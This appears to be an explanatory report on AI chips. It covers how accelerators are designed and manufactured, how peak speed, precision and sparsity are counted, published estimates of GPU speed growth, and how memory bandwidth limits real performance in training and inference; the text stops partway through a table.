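# AI chips: trends in speed, price and energy use, and who can make them

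## What an AI chip is, how it is made and how it is measured

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor designed to do the many simultaneous calculations that artificial intelligence models require. Training adjusts a model's numerical weights until its outputs fit the training data, and inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's GPUs are merchant chips, which are sold to any customer who can legally buy them. Trainium is a custom chip, which Amazon designed mainly for its own data centres. Large models need thousands of these chips working together. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes them as the most important physical input to AI. Epoch AI tracks trends in the field and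 produced many of the public estimates of chip numbers.

GPUs began as hardware for drawing images, which involves repeating the same small calculation for millions of pixels. Nvidia's line of data-centre GPUs began in 2006. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), the company added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and dedicated matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, in 2017. Google designed its TPUs for neural networks from the start.

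### Why matrix multiplication shapes the chip

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of the work in a layer is computing weighted sums. Each output is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. If the weights are arranged in one grid of numbers and the inputs for many words or images in another, computing all these sums amounts to multiplying two matrices. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, treats a deep learning model as in effect a long series of such multiplications.

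Multiplying two matrices, each with n rows and n columns, takes roughly 2n³ operations on 2n² input numbers, because each of the n² entries in the result needs n multiplications and about n additions. With n = 1,000, that is two billion operations on two million numbers. No entry of the result depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can compute them all at once. Because each input number is used in about a thousand operations, the chip can fetch it from memory once and reuse it many times, which keeps the arithmetic units from idling while data arrive.

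A general-purpose processor, or CPU, makes poor use of this regularity. Its few powerful cores are designed for programs whose next step is hard to predict. Much of their circuitry is used to predict which branch a program will take and to reorder instructions during waits, as the newsletter ByteByteGo notes in *How Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) Works?* Matrix multiplication is predictable, so a GPU instead uses thousands of simple cores to apply one instruction to many data items at once. Tensor Cores are built specifically for matrix arithmetic. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a single first-generation Tensor Core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one cycle of the chip's clock, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps.

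The TPU is even more specialised. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of typically 128 by 128 cells (16,384 in all), each of which multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running sum and passes the sum to the next cell. The weights stay in the grid while the inputs stream through, so intermediate results don't have to return to memory. Control logic takes up under 2% of the first TPU's area, far less than in a CPU or GPU, according to lecture slides from East Carolina University (2025). The chapter *How to Think About TPUs* in How To Scale Your Model attributes part of the TPU's efficiency to having little control logic per arithmetic unit, but adds that this limits work in which the next step depends on the data. GPUs are more flexible and include features for tasks unrelated to neural networks, such as genomics.

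### From design to server

Making an AI chip starts with its design. Companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon decide what the chip should do, describe its logic in detail, test that description in simulation and use electronic design automation software to turn it into a physical layout. These companies are fabless, meaning they own no chip factories. Each layout works for only one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, because it must follow the rules the factory supplies. (Node names such as 5nm and 3nm no longer correspond to a length on the chip.) Grunewald and Phenicie estimate in *How AI Chips Are Made* that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Google's first four TPU generations entered service 27, 15 and 15 months apart, although their design periods may have overlapped. Some firms split the work with another company. Google decides the architecture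 of its TPUs, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and places the orders with the factory (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, 2025).

The layout then goes to a foundry, a firm that manufactures other companies' designs. For most leading AI chips, this is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 300 mm across. It deposits a thin layer of material on the wafer, adds a light-sensitive coating, and projects a pattern onto the coating through a photomask, which works like a stencil. At the leading edge, meaning the newest nodes in volume production, the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Developing the coating opens gaps in it, and the foundry etches away the material exposed there. Repeating this process many times builds the transistors, the tiny switches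 that perform the logic, and then the metal wiring above them. The sequence has hundreds of steps and commonly takes three months or more at the leading edge. One wafer produces dozens of working AI dies, which are the individual chips cut from it. Contamination or a faulty step can ruin other dies, and the share that works, called the yield, strongly affects cost.

Meanwhile, memory manufacturers, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the processor. They fabricate memory dies on separate wafers, then stack the dies and connect them vertically. This also takes months, and the stacks must be ready before packaging can begin.

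Manufacturers then test the processor wafer and cut it into dies, which takes an estimated one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI's work on chip components. Dies that pass are packaged using CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's method of mounting processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Early testing saves money because a failure during packaging can scrap a good processor die along with the expensive memory attached to it. The finished package then goes through functional tests and a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks. TSMC does much of this work, and specialist assembly and test companies do the rest.

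Server makers, contract manufacturers or the large cloud companies then build the packages into machines, usually within weeks. A common server holds eight GPUs. The main format for Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. After delivery, the data centre still has to install the machines and connect them to power before the chips can be used.

The total production time is less certain than the individual steps suggest. Epoch AI assumes that a finished processor wafer leaves the factory about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships (range 8 to 14). Another Epoch AI analysis puts die fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, perhaps because it counts from a point when the wafer is still in production. Going from blank wafer to shipped accelerator takes around half a year, including the full time in the factory. The chips that reach customers in one quarter therefore reflect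 decisions made at least two quarters earlier.

### Speed, memory, power and price

Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. Each addition or multiplication is one operation, so a combined multiply-and-add counts as two. Epoch AI counts the same way when it estimates the computation behind a model. Because modern chips perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second, the usual unit is the TFLOP/s, or a trillion operations per second. Makers advertise a chip's peak speed, a theoretical maximum that chips seldom reach in real work.

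A chip's peak speed means little unless the precision, the number of bits used for each number, is also given. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and its variant BF16 use 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. INT8 is an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Using fewer bits makes values less exact, but it also allows smaller circuits and reduces the amount of data to move. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Neural networks work well enough with less exact values that AI developers have moved steadily towards shorter formats.

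Advertised speeds can also mislead by assuming that many of the values in a matrix are zero. Since 2020, Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. This structured sparsity doubles the theoretical peak speed, but it helps only models whose weights fit the pattern. The speed without this assumption is called the dense speed. The figures below compare sparse and dense speeds for the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. The sparse speeds come from Nvidia's product page, and the dense ones come from *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a page by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The FP32 speed, which comes from the ordinary cores, has no sparse version.

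| Format on the H100 | Dense peak (trillion operations per second) | Peak with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | none |
| FP16 and BF16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| FP4 | not supported | not supported |

Nvidia marks the sparse figures only with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen warns users of its computing cluster, on the page *H100*, that the values without sparsity are half as large. Even careful analysts can mix the two. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32, which matches the sparse INT8 speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second. The advantage is about 30 times for dense arithmetic. Peak speeds from here on are dense.

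A chip's memory is measured by its capacity, which is how much data its HBM can hold, and its bandwidth, which is how fast that data can travel to the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. In that time the processor could, at peak, perform more than 20 trillion 16-bit operations. Any task that uses each number it reads only a few times will therefore leave most of that computing power idle.

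Thermal design power (TDP) is roughly the highest power a chip can draw continuously, and it determines how much heat the cooling system must remove. The H100's TDP is up to 700 watts. TDP covers only the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, puts an AI data centre's total power draw at about twice the combined TDP of its chips.

The launch price is what a buyer pays when a chip first comes out, about $34,000 for the H100. It is convenient for comparing generations but a poor guide to later prices, as the H100 reportedly sold for $20,000 to $25,000 by late 2024. A chip that its designer keeps for its own use has no launch price. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI instead uses an estimate of what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom.

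### The H100-equivalent

Adding up the world's AI chips by number would treat a small, old chip and a large, new one alike. Epoch AI therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit speed of an H100)

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to the number of 8-bit operations one H100 performs per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so 1.5 of them count as one H100-equivalent. The H100 is the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The measure uses 8-bit operations because the large laboratories now use that precision widely for both training and inference.

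Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy. It is based on paper specifications and ignores memory. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Nvidia's H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H200's memory as 141 gigabytes at 4.8 terabytes per second. The H200 is therefore better for inference, yet each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. The unit also leaves out software quality and the links between chips, which any model too large for one chip depends on. These omissions are large enough to change conclusions. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models carrying out long tasks in many steps) grew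 nearly twice as much in a year as its 8-bit computing power.

The choice of 8 bits favours some chips over others. Google's TPU v3 runs 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 16-bit, so it counts as 0.06 of an H100; a comparison at 16 bits would double that figure. Nvidia's B200 can perform 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, but the count excludes this extra speed. Epoch AI replies that the choice hardly matters for most chips because peak speed tends to rise in proportion as the number of bits falls, which is fair for chips of similar age. The problem is greater for chips with no published 8-bit speed, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, for which You and colleagues assume twice the 16-bit figure. H100-equivalents are good for describing how much raw arithmetic exists but much weaker for forecasting how many users a set of chips can serve.

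### Growth rates, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Some researchers express progress in chips as growth per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, it stands at (1 + g)^T times its starting value after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For growth of 40% a year, g is 0.40 and T is 0.693 / 0.336, or about 2.1 years. This is shorter than the 2.5 years you get by dividing 100% by 40%, since each year's growth builds on the last. Growth "by a factor of 1.4" also means growth of 40%, because g is the factor minus one.

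Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 41% a year. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965 as a doubling every year, and changed the period to two years in 1975. It is an empirical trend, not a physical law, and Moore's original point was economic, about the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Most of the increase came from making transistors smaller. Reducing a transistor's length and width by 30% each lets about twice as many fit in the same area. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Moore's law covers only the number of transistors, while a chip's speed also depends on how fast they switch and how the designer uses them.

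Smaller transistors used to make chips faster without making them hotter, a pattern called Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor k, it can switch k times faster while using 1/k² of the power. It also takes up 1/k² of the area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This stopped working around 2004, according to 2025 slides by the computer architect Norman Jouppi, who led the design of Google's first TPU. Engineers could no longer lower voltage in proportion to size, because transistors at very low voltage leak current even when they are off. With voltage and clock speed held constant, doubling the number of transistors in an area raises the heat from that area by about 40%. Faster clocks would add more heat, so clock speeds levelled off, and designers used the additional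 transistors for more arithmetic units running in parallel. Matrix multiplication can easily keep these units busy, which is often difficult with ordinary programs.

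## How fast AI chips have become, and why

In 2007 Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPU, the Tesla C870, could perform 0.35 trillion floating-point operations per second. Its 2025 B300 can perform 2,250 trillion at 16-bit precision, about 6,400 times as many. Published estimates of the growth rate range from 23% to 138% a year, because they include different chips and count different peak speeds for the same chip. These choices matter because growth compounds. Over ten years, speed increases about 22-fold at 36% a year and about 124-fold at 62%.

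### The trend in Nvidia's GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues gathered specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the C870 to the B300. They took peak speeds from Nvidia's documents where they could and from online hardware databases otherwise, and they treated a package with several dies as one GPU. For each precision they fitted an exponential curve:

speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary regression can estimate. Yearly growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. At 16 bits, β is about 0.48, so speed grew 62.3% a year and doubled every 1.43 years. The researchers repeated the regression with only the best chip of each year, 18 in all.

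| Precision | Growth per year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs | Growth per year, best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 68.7% |
| FP32 | 51.4% | 1.67 years | about 58% |
| FP64, GPUs with many 64-bit cores | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 41.2% |
| FP64, GPUs with few 64-bit cores | 20.1% | 3.79 years | not estimated |

The 68.7% annual growth rate is slightly below that of Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Moore's law and Dennard scaling were both in full force. Counting the doubling from structured sparsity would raise the 16-bit rate for all GPUs to 73%. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly, at 22.6% a year.

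Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit arithmetic but AI does not, and Nvidia has stopped giving 64-bit cores much space on its chips. The 64-bit speed of its best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has few 64-bit cores. For Rubin, the 2026 generation, Nvidia lists 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second on ordinary cores, compared with 34 trillion for the H100's generation. Rubin reaches 200 trillion on matrix work by emulation, which combines several passes through low-precision Tensor Cores into one exact result.

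Two of the study's choices raise its growth rates for 16-bit and 32-bit speeds. First, Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study uses the 32-bit speeds of earlier chips in the 16-bit series, which makes the switch to shorter numbers look like a gain in speed. Second, once Tensor Cores support a precision, the study uses their speed instead of the ordinary cores'. At 32 bits this means counting TF32, which has only 19 bits, as Epoch AI points out. The ordinary cores of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, from 2024, perform 80 trillion true 32-bit operations per second. Using that figure instead of the TF32 speed lowers the growth rate since the C870 from 51% a year to 38%.

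### Why Epoch AI's estimates differ

Epoch AI's early estimates are close to that 38%. Epoch AI first studied 47 chips common in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023, along with 1,948 other GPUs, and found that 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years in both groups. Too few chips had Tensor Cores to estimate a trend for them, so the analysis compares their speed with each chip's own 32-bit speed. At 16 bits, Tensor Cores were about 8 times as fast on average, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) used a database of more than 170 accelerators and found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, with Tensor Cores again adding a gain on top of the trend.

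Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a broad sample gives rarely used chips as much weight as the dominant ones. Their own sample has a milder form of the same problem, since it includes 16 models from Nvidia's Ampere generation alone and weights them equally, regardless of how many of each Nvidia sold. They also argue that Tensor Cores and ordinary cores belong in one series because Nvidia can shrink one to make room for the other on the same chip. The treatment of Tensor Cores probably explains more of the gap than the choice of chips, because Epoch AI found nearly identical growth among machine-learning chips and general GPUs.

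Speeds of individual chips help show how large the effect is. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, lists several in a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). From the C870 in 2007 to the M40 in 2015, speed rose from 0.35 to 6.84 trillion operations per second, or 45% a year. Sixteen-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 then raised it to 125 trillion, an 18-fold jump in two years. After that, 16-bit speed grew 47% a year, doubling every 1.8 years, to reach Rubin's 4,000 trillion in 2026. A straight line fitted through the whole period spreads the jump evenly across it and so overstates growth in an ordinary year. Therefore, 47% is a safer starting point than 62% for projecting 16-bit speed, unless another invention on the scale of the Tensor Core comes along.

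In November 2026 Epoch AI gave a higher figure than before, estimating that raw machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. That is almost the same as the 62.3% for Nvidia's GPUs. The two figures may be close largely because Epoch AI's period starts just before the jump of 2016 and 2017.

The lowest estimate, 23% a year, comes from Martin Baily and other economists studying generative AI and productivity. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the economists' database, which mixes mobile and desktop GPUs with data-centre ones and mainly lists the speeds of ordinary cores.

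### Huang's law

The highest estimate comes from Huang's law, the claim that the performance of Nvidia's GPUs on AI work more than doubles every year. It is named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column later popularized it. That column put the gain at 317 times between November 2012 and May 2020, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. By 2023 Dally was reporting a gain of 1,000 times in ten years, and *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) reported 5,000 times in twelve.

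| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | FP16 on Tensor Cores |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | INT8 on Tensor Cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8 with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | FP8 with sparsity |
| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | FP4 with sparsity |

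The number format shrinks from 32 bits in the first row to 4 bits in the last. Speeds from 2020 onwards also include the doubling for sparsity, though SemiAnalysis says nobody uses this kind of sparsity in practice. On 32-bit arithmetic with ordinary cores, the B200's generation is about 20 times as fast as the K20X.

Huang himself claimed in a 2024 keynote that chips had become 1,000 times faster in eight years. He compared the P100, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Del Sozzo and colleagues convert this to growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, and call it an overestimate. Comparing the two chips' dense 16-bit speeds gives 82% a year, and even that rate is high in large part because the comparison starts just before Tensor Cores appeared.

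Mixing precisions is partly justified, because developers did move to shorter numbers. Apart from the sparsity, the series therefore roughly tracks the fastest arithmetic a buyer could choose at each date. It is a poor basis for forecasts, however, because the number of bits cannot keep falling.

### Where the speed came from

Comparing the P100 of 2016 with the H100 of 2022 lets us separate several causes of the increase in speed. The calculation below assumes that ordinary cores run 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit arithmetic, so the H100's ordinary cores would perform 134 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

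| Step from the P100 to the H100 | Speed after the step (trillion operations per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| P100, 16-bit, ordinary cores | 21.2 | |
| More and faster ordinary cores | 134 | 6.3 times |
| Tensor Cores | 989 | 7.4 times |
| 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit | 1,979 | 2 times |
| Structured sparsity, if the model allows it | 3,958 | 2 times |

At equal precision and without sparsity, the H100 is 47 times as fast as the P100. The 6.3-fold gain in ordinary arithmetic came from smaller transistors, a larger area of silicon and a faster clock. The clock probably contributed only a small part, since clock speeds had already levelled off in the mid-2000s, and most of the gain must have come from fitting more cores on the chip. The H100 has 16,896 ordinary cores, each of which can complete one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so it needs a clock of just under 2 gigahertz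 to reach its 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Dies of that size nearly always contain defects, so Nvidia designs in 18,432 cores and switches off the faulty or surplus ones.

Tensor Cores gain speed by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A processor uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it needs, according to Dally's figures for an older 45nm process. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the useful work. One Tensor Core instruction performs a block of multiplications that uses 110 picojoules, and the overhead drops to 22%. A chip with a fixed power limit can use the saved energy for more arithmetic.

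Shorter numbers help because multiplying them takes much smaller circuits. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. Dally's figures are consistent with this, with a 32-bit floating-point multiplier taking up 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one 1,640, less than a quarter as much. Halving the bits usually only doubles a chip's speed, probably because the wiring, registers and memory that supply the numbers shrink only in proportion to the numbers' length.

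Dally divides the 5,000-fold gain from the K20X to the B200 differently:

- number formats: 32 times
- more complex instructions, including those for Tensor Cores: 12.5 times
- manufacturing process: 3 times
- sparsity: 2 times
- die size: 2 times

These factors multiply to 4,800, which is close to the total, but Dally's estimate for number formats is generous. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and by the usual rule that each halving doubles speed, that gives a factor of 8. Dally attributes a factor of 6 to process and die size combined, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use shorter numbers or Tensor Cores, became 20 times faster. There is no single correct way to divide up the gain, because any saving in circuit area lets designers add more circuits. Still, the published speeds suggest that better manufacturing and more silicon contributed more than Dally estimates.

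The same talks also show where the B200's gain over the H100 came from. In the earlier talk, number formats account for a 16-fold gain and the manufacturing process for a 2.5-fold gain, and die size is not listed. Compared with the later talk, this means the B200 gained a factor of 2 from 4-bit numbers, another factor of 2 from its second die and a factor of about 1.2 from the process.

### The chips of 2025 and 2026

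Until recently, new Nvidia chips were faster than their predecessors at every AI precision, but the B300, from 2025, was not. All speeds in the table are dense and in trillions of operations per second.

| Precision | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | not supported | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |

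The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 and 8 bits, but it is more than 50% faster at 4 bits. Its 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, instead of the usual 2 times. Slides by NVIDIA (2025) list the same ratio for a full rack of these chips, with 1.1 million trillion dense 4-bit operations per second against 0.36 million trillion at 8 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues suggest that Nvidia reused transistors that were previously used for 64-bit arithmetic.

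With Rubin, 8-bit speed has also risen more than 16-bit speed. A Rubin GPU is 1.8 times as fast as a B200 at 16 bits, but 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits and at 4 bits. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, so one Rubin counts as 8.8 of them, although it replaces only four H100s for 16-bit work. NVIDIA lists its main Rubin system, a rack of 72 GPUs, as in full production. As Rubin spreads, totals in H100-equivalents will grow faster than the capacity for 16-bit work.

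Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin in inference, a figure listed on its product page as a sparse specification. The dense figure, which Nvidia gives for training, is 35,000 trillion. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Nvidia had promised up to 22 terabytes per second in an earlier technical article, so figures published before large-scale production deserve some caution. Speed per GPU also depends on what Nvidia counts as a GPU. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would count each die as a GPU from Rubin onwards, which would have halved the speed per GPU and doubled the number in a rack. On its current product page, Nvidia instead counts each package, which contains two compute dies, as one GPU.

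Nvidia's rivals have moved in the same direction. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) lists AMD's MI350X and MI355X, which support 6-bit and 4-bit formats, and Google's seventh-generation TPU. At 16 bits, the MI355X performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second, which makes it 1.12 times as fast as the B300. Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast as the MI355X. Google's chip, at 2.3 H100-equivalents, has about a quarter of Rubin's 8-bit speed. But Google designs its TPUs to work in very large groups, so a comparison of single chips is a poor guide to whole systems.

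### Which gains can continue

In his 2024 slides, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. But academic researchers Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, because many of the gains came from measures that may soon yield less.

Lower precision has the clearest limit. A format with b bits can represent at most 2^b different values, which is 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8, 16 at 4 and 4 at 2. By the usual rule that halving the bits doubles the speed, going from 4 bits to 1 would make chips at most 4 times faster, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further.

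Engineers have made 4-bit numbers workable partly by sharing information between them. In one method Dally describes, each group of 16 to 64 values has its own scale factor, so the 4 bits only have to distinguish values within the group. A test chip using this method ran the language model BERT with negligible loss of accuracy. The spacing of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent also matters. The worst rounding error is 33% with evenly spaced whole numbers and 9% with logarithmic spacing. Improvements like these may let developers use 4 bits for more of their work, which would bring real speed closer to the advertised peak.

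The B300 appears to speed up one kind of arithmetic by taking silicon from another, which can continue only while there is silicon left to take. Most of the original gain from Tensor Cores has also been used up, because once instruction overhead is down to 22% of the useful work, removing all of it would cut the energy for these operations by less than a fifth. Skipping more zeros could help in principle, but few users have adopted the existing hardware feature for this in six years.

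That leaves the number of transistors. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin GPU has 336 billion, 4.2 times the H100's 80 billion. Its 16-bit speed is 4.0 times as high. Four years of design work therefore produced no more speed per transistor at this precision, and the gain of about 42% a year matches the pace of Moore's law. Half of the increase in transistors came from using two dies instead of one. The number per die rose from 80 billion to 168 billion, doubling about every 3.7 years. NVIDIA could add a third and fourth die, but each would need as much silicon as the last and add to the package's power draw, so speed per unit area of silicon would not improve.

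## Memory bandwidth and the speed chips reach in use

A chip reaches its peak speed only if all its arithmetic units have numbers to work on in every cycle. Numbers often arrive too slowly from the chip's own memory or from other chips, leaving the units idle. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's published peaks also assume the boost clock, the fastest rate at which the chip can run. How much of the peak a user gets depends heavily on the kind of work.

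### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the effect of memory with the roofline rule:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph, attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. The roofline model is named after this shape.

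A chip's peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must do on each byte it reads from memory to reach that peak. The P100 of 2016 has a 16-bit peak of 21.2 trillion operations per second and a bandwidth of 0.73 terabytes per second, so it needs 29 operations per byte. The H100 of 2022, with 989 trillion operations and 3.35 terabytes per second, needs 295. The requirement rose tenfold in six years because peak speed grew 47-fold and bandwidth only 4.6-fold.

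For a program that does 100 operations per byte, the P100's memory can supply data for 73 trillion operations per second. That is more than its arithmetic units can do, so the program runs at the chip's peak of 21.2 trillion. The H100's memory can supply data for only 335 trillion, about a third of that chip's peak. The H100 therefore runs this program 16 times as fast as the P100, although its peak speed is 47 times as high. At 10 operations per byte, memory limits both chips, and the H100 is only 4.6 times as fast.

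Large matrix multiplications perform many operations per byte moved to or from memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ operations. At 16 bits each number occupies two bytes, so reading both matrices once and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, or one byte for every n/3 operations. The P100 could therefore run at full speed on matrices with about 90 rows, while the H100 needs about 890. Training easily uses matrices of that size because it passes thousands of words through the model together.

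### Why generating text leaves most of the arithmetic idle

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model's weights. With a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per pass. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte, so the chip does 2 operations per byte it reads, while the H100 needs 591 to reach its peak 8-bit speed. Reuther and colleagues report that generative models more often multiply a matrix by a single column of numbers than earlier neural networks did, which mostly multiplied matrices by matrices.

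*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of 20 H100s running a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights. Producing one token takes 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic and 27 milliseconds of reading memory, so the chips use about 0.2% of their peak speed. The example assumes that each H100 performs 3,000 trillion operations per second, which is too high for dense arithmetic. With the dense figure of 1,979 trillion and the full 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds and the reading 24, so the chips still use only 0.3% of their peak speed. The user gets at most 42 tokens per second, and chips with ten times the peak speed but the same memory would be hardly any faster.

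The usual remedy is batching, or running many users' requests through the model in the same pass. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's inputs. In this example, a batch of 100 users raises the work to 200 operations per byte and utilisation to about a third, while each token still takes about 24 milliseconds. Adding users barely affects speed until the arithmetic units become fully busy at around 300 users, after which each extra user slows everyone down.

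Real systems fall short of this because each user also has a context. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token, the chip stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens and reads them back each time. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, because users share the model's weights but not their contexts. These results also take up memory, and in the example above the weights alone fill all 1.6 terabytes. AI agents make contexts longer because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog, cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

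Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) includes two results for Nvidia's Rubin systems that show how much speed each user gives up in a large batch. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons published these results in November 2026.

| Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each user | Time within which 90% of requests get a first token |
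|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The larger batch produces 61 times as much text, but each user receives text at a fifth of the speed after a much longer wait. A figure for tokens per second therefore means little without the batch size. One alternative is goodput, the number of requests per second that a system completes within set limits on waiting time. As requests increase, total output can keep rising while goodput falls, because more answers arrive too late. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, treats the choice of batch size as a trade-off between speed and cost. He uses a mathematical model with limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay to find the batch size and division of work among chips that give the fastest text at each cost per token.

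### How memory has grown

Across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Both grew less than half as fast as 16-bit speed. Among the best chips of each year, memory size and bandwidth grew by almost 30% a year, doubling about every 2.7 years. HBM, which Nvidia adopted in 2016, probably explains much of the difference. It connects to the processor through a very wide interface, while many cheaper data-centre GPUs still use GDDR, an older and slower type of memory developed for graphics. Even among the best chips, 16-bit speed per unit of bandwidth grew 30% a year.

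Epoch AI's early study of machine-learning hardware, which the electronics site ALLPCB reposted, found a similar gap. Memory bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

These long-run averages hide a recent change. The table applies the roofline rule to four generations, using the B200's bandwidth as listed by SemiAnalysis.

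| Chip | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Operations per byte needed for 16-bit peak | Operations per byte needed for 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 0.73 | 29 | no separate 8-bit peak |
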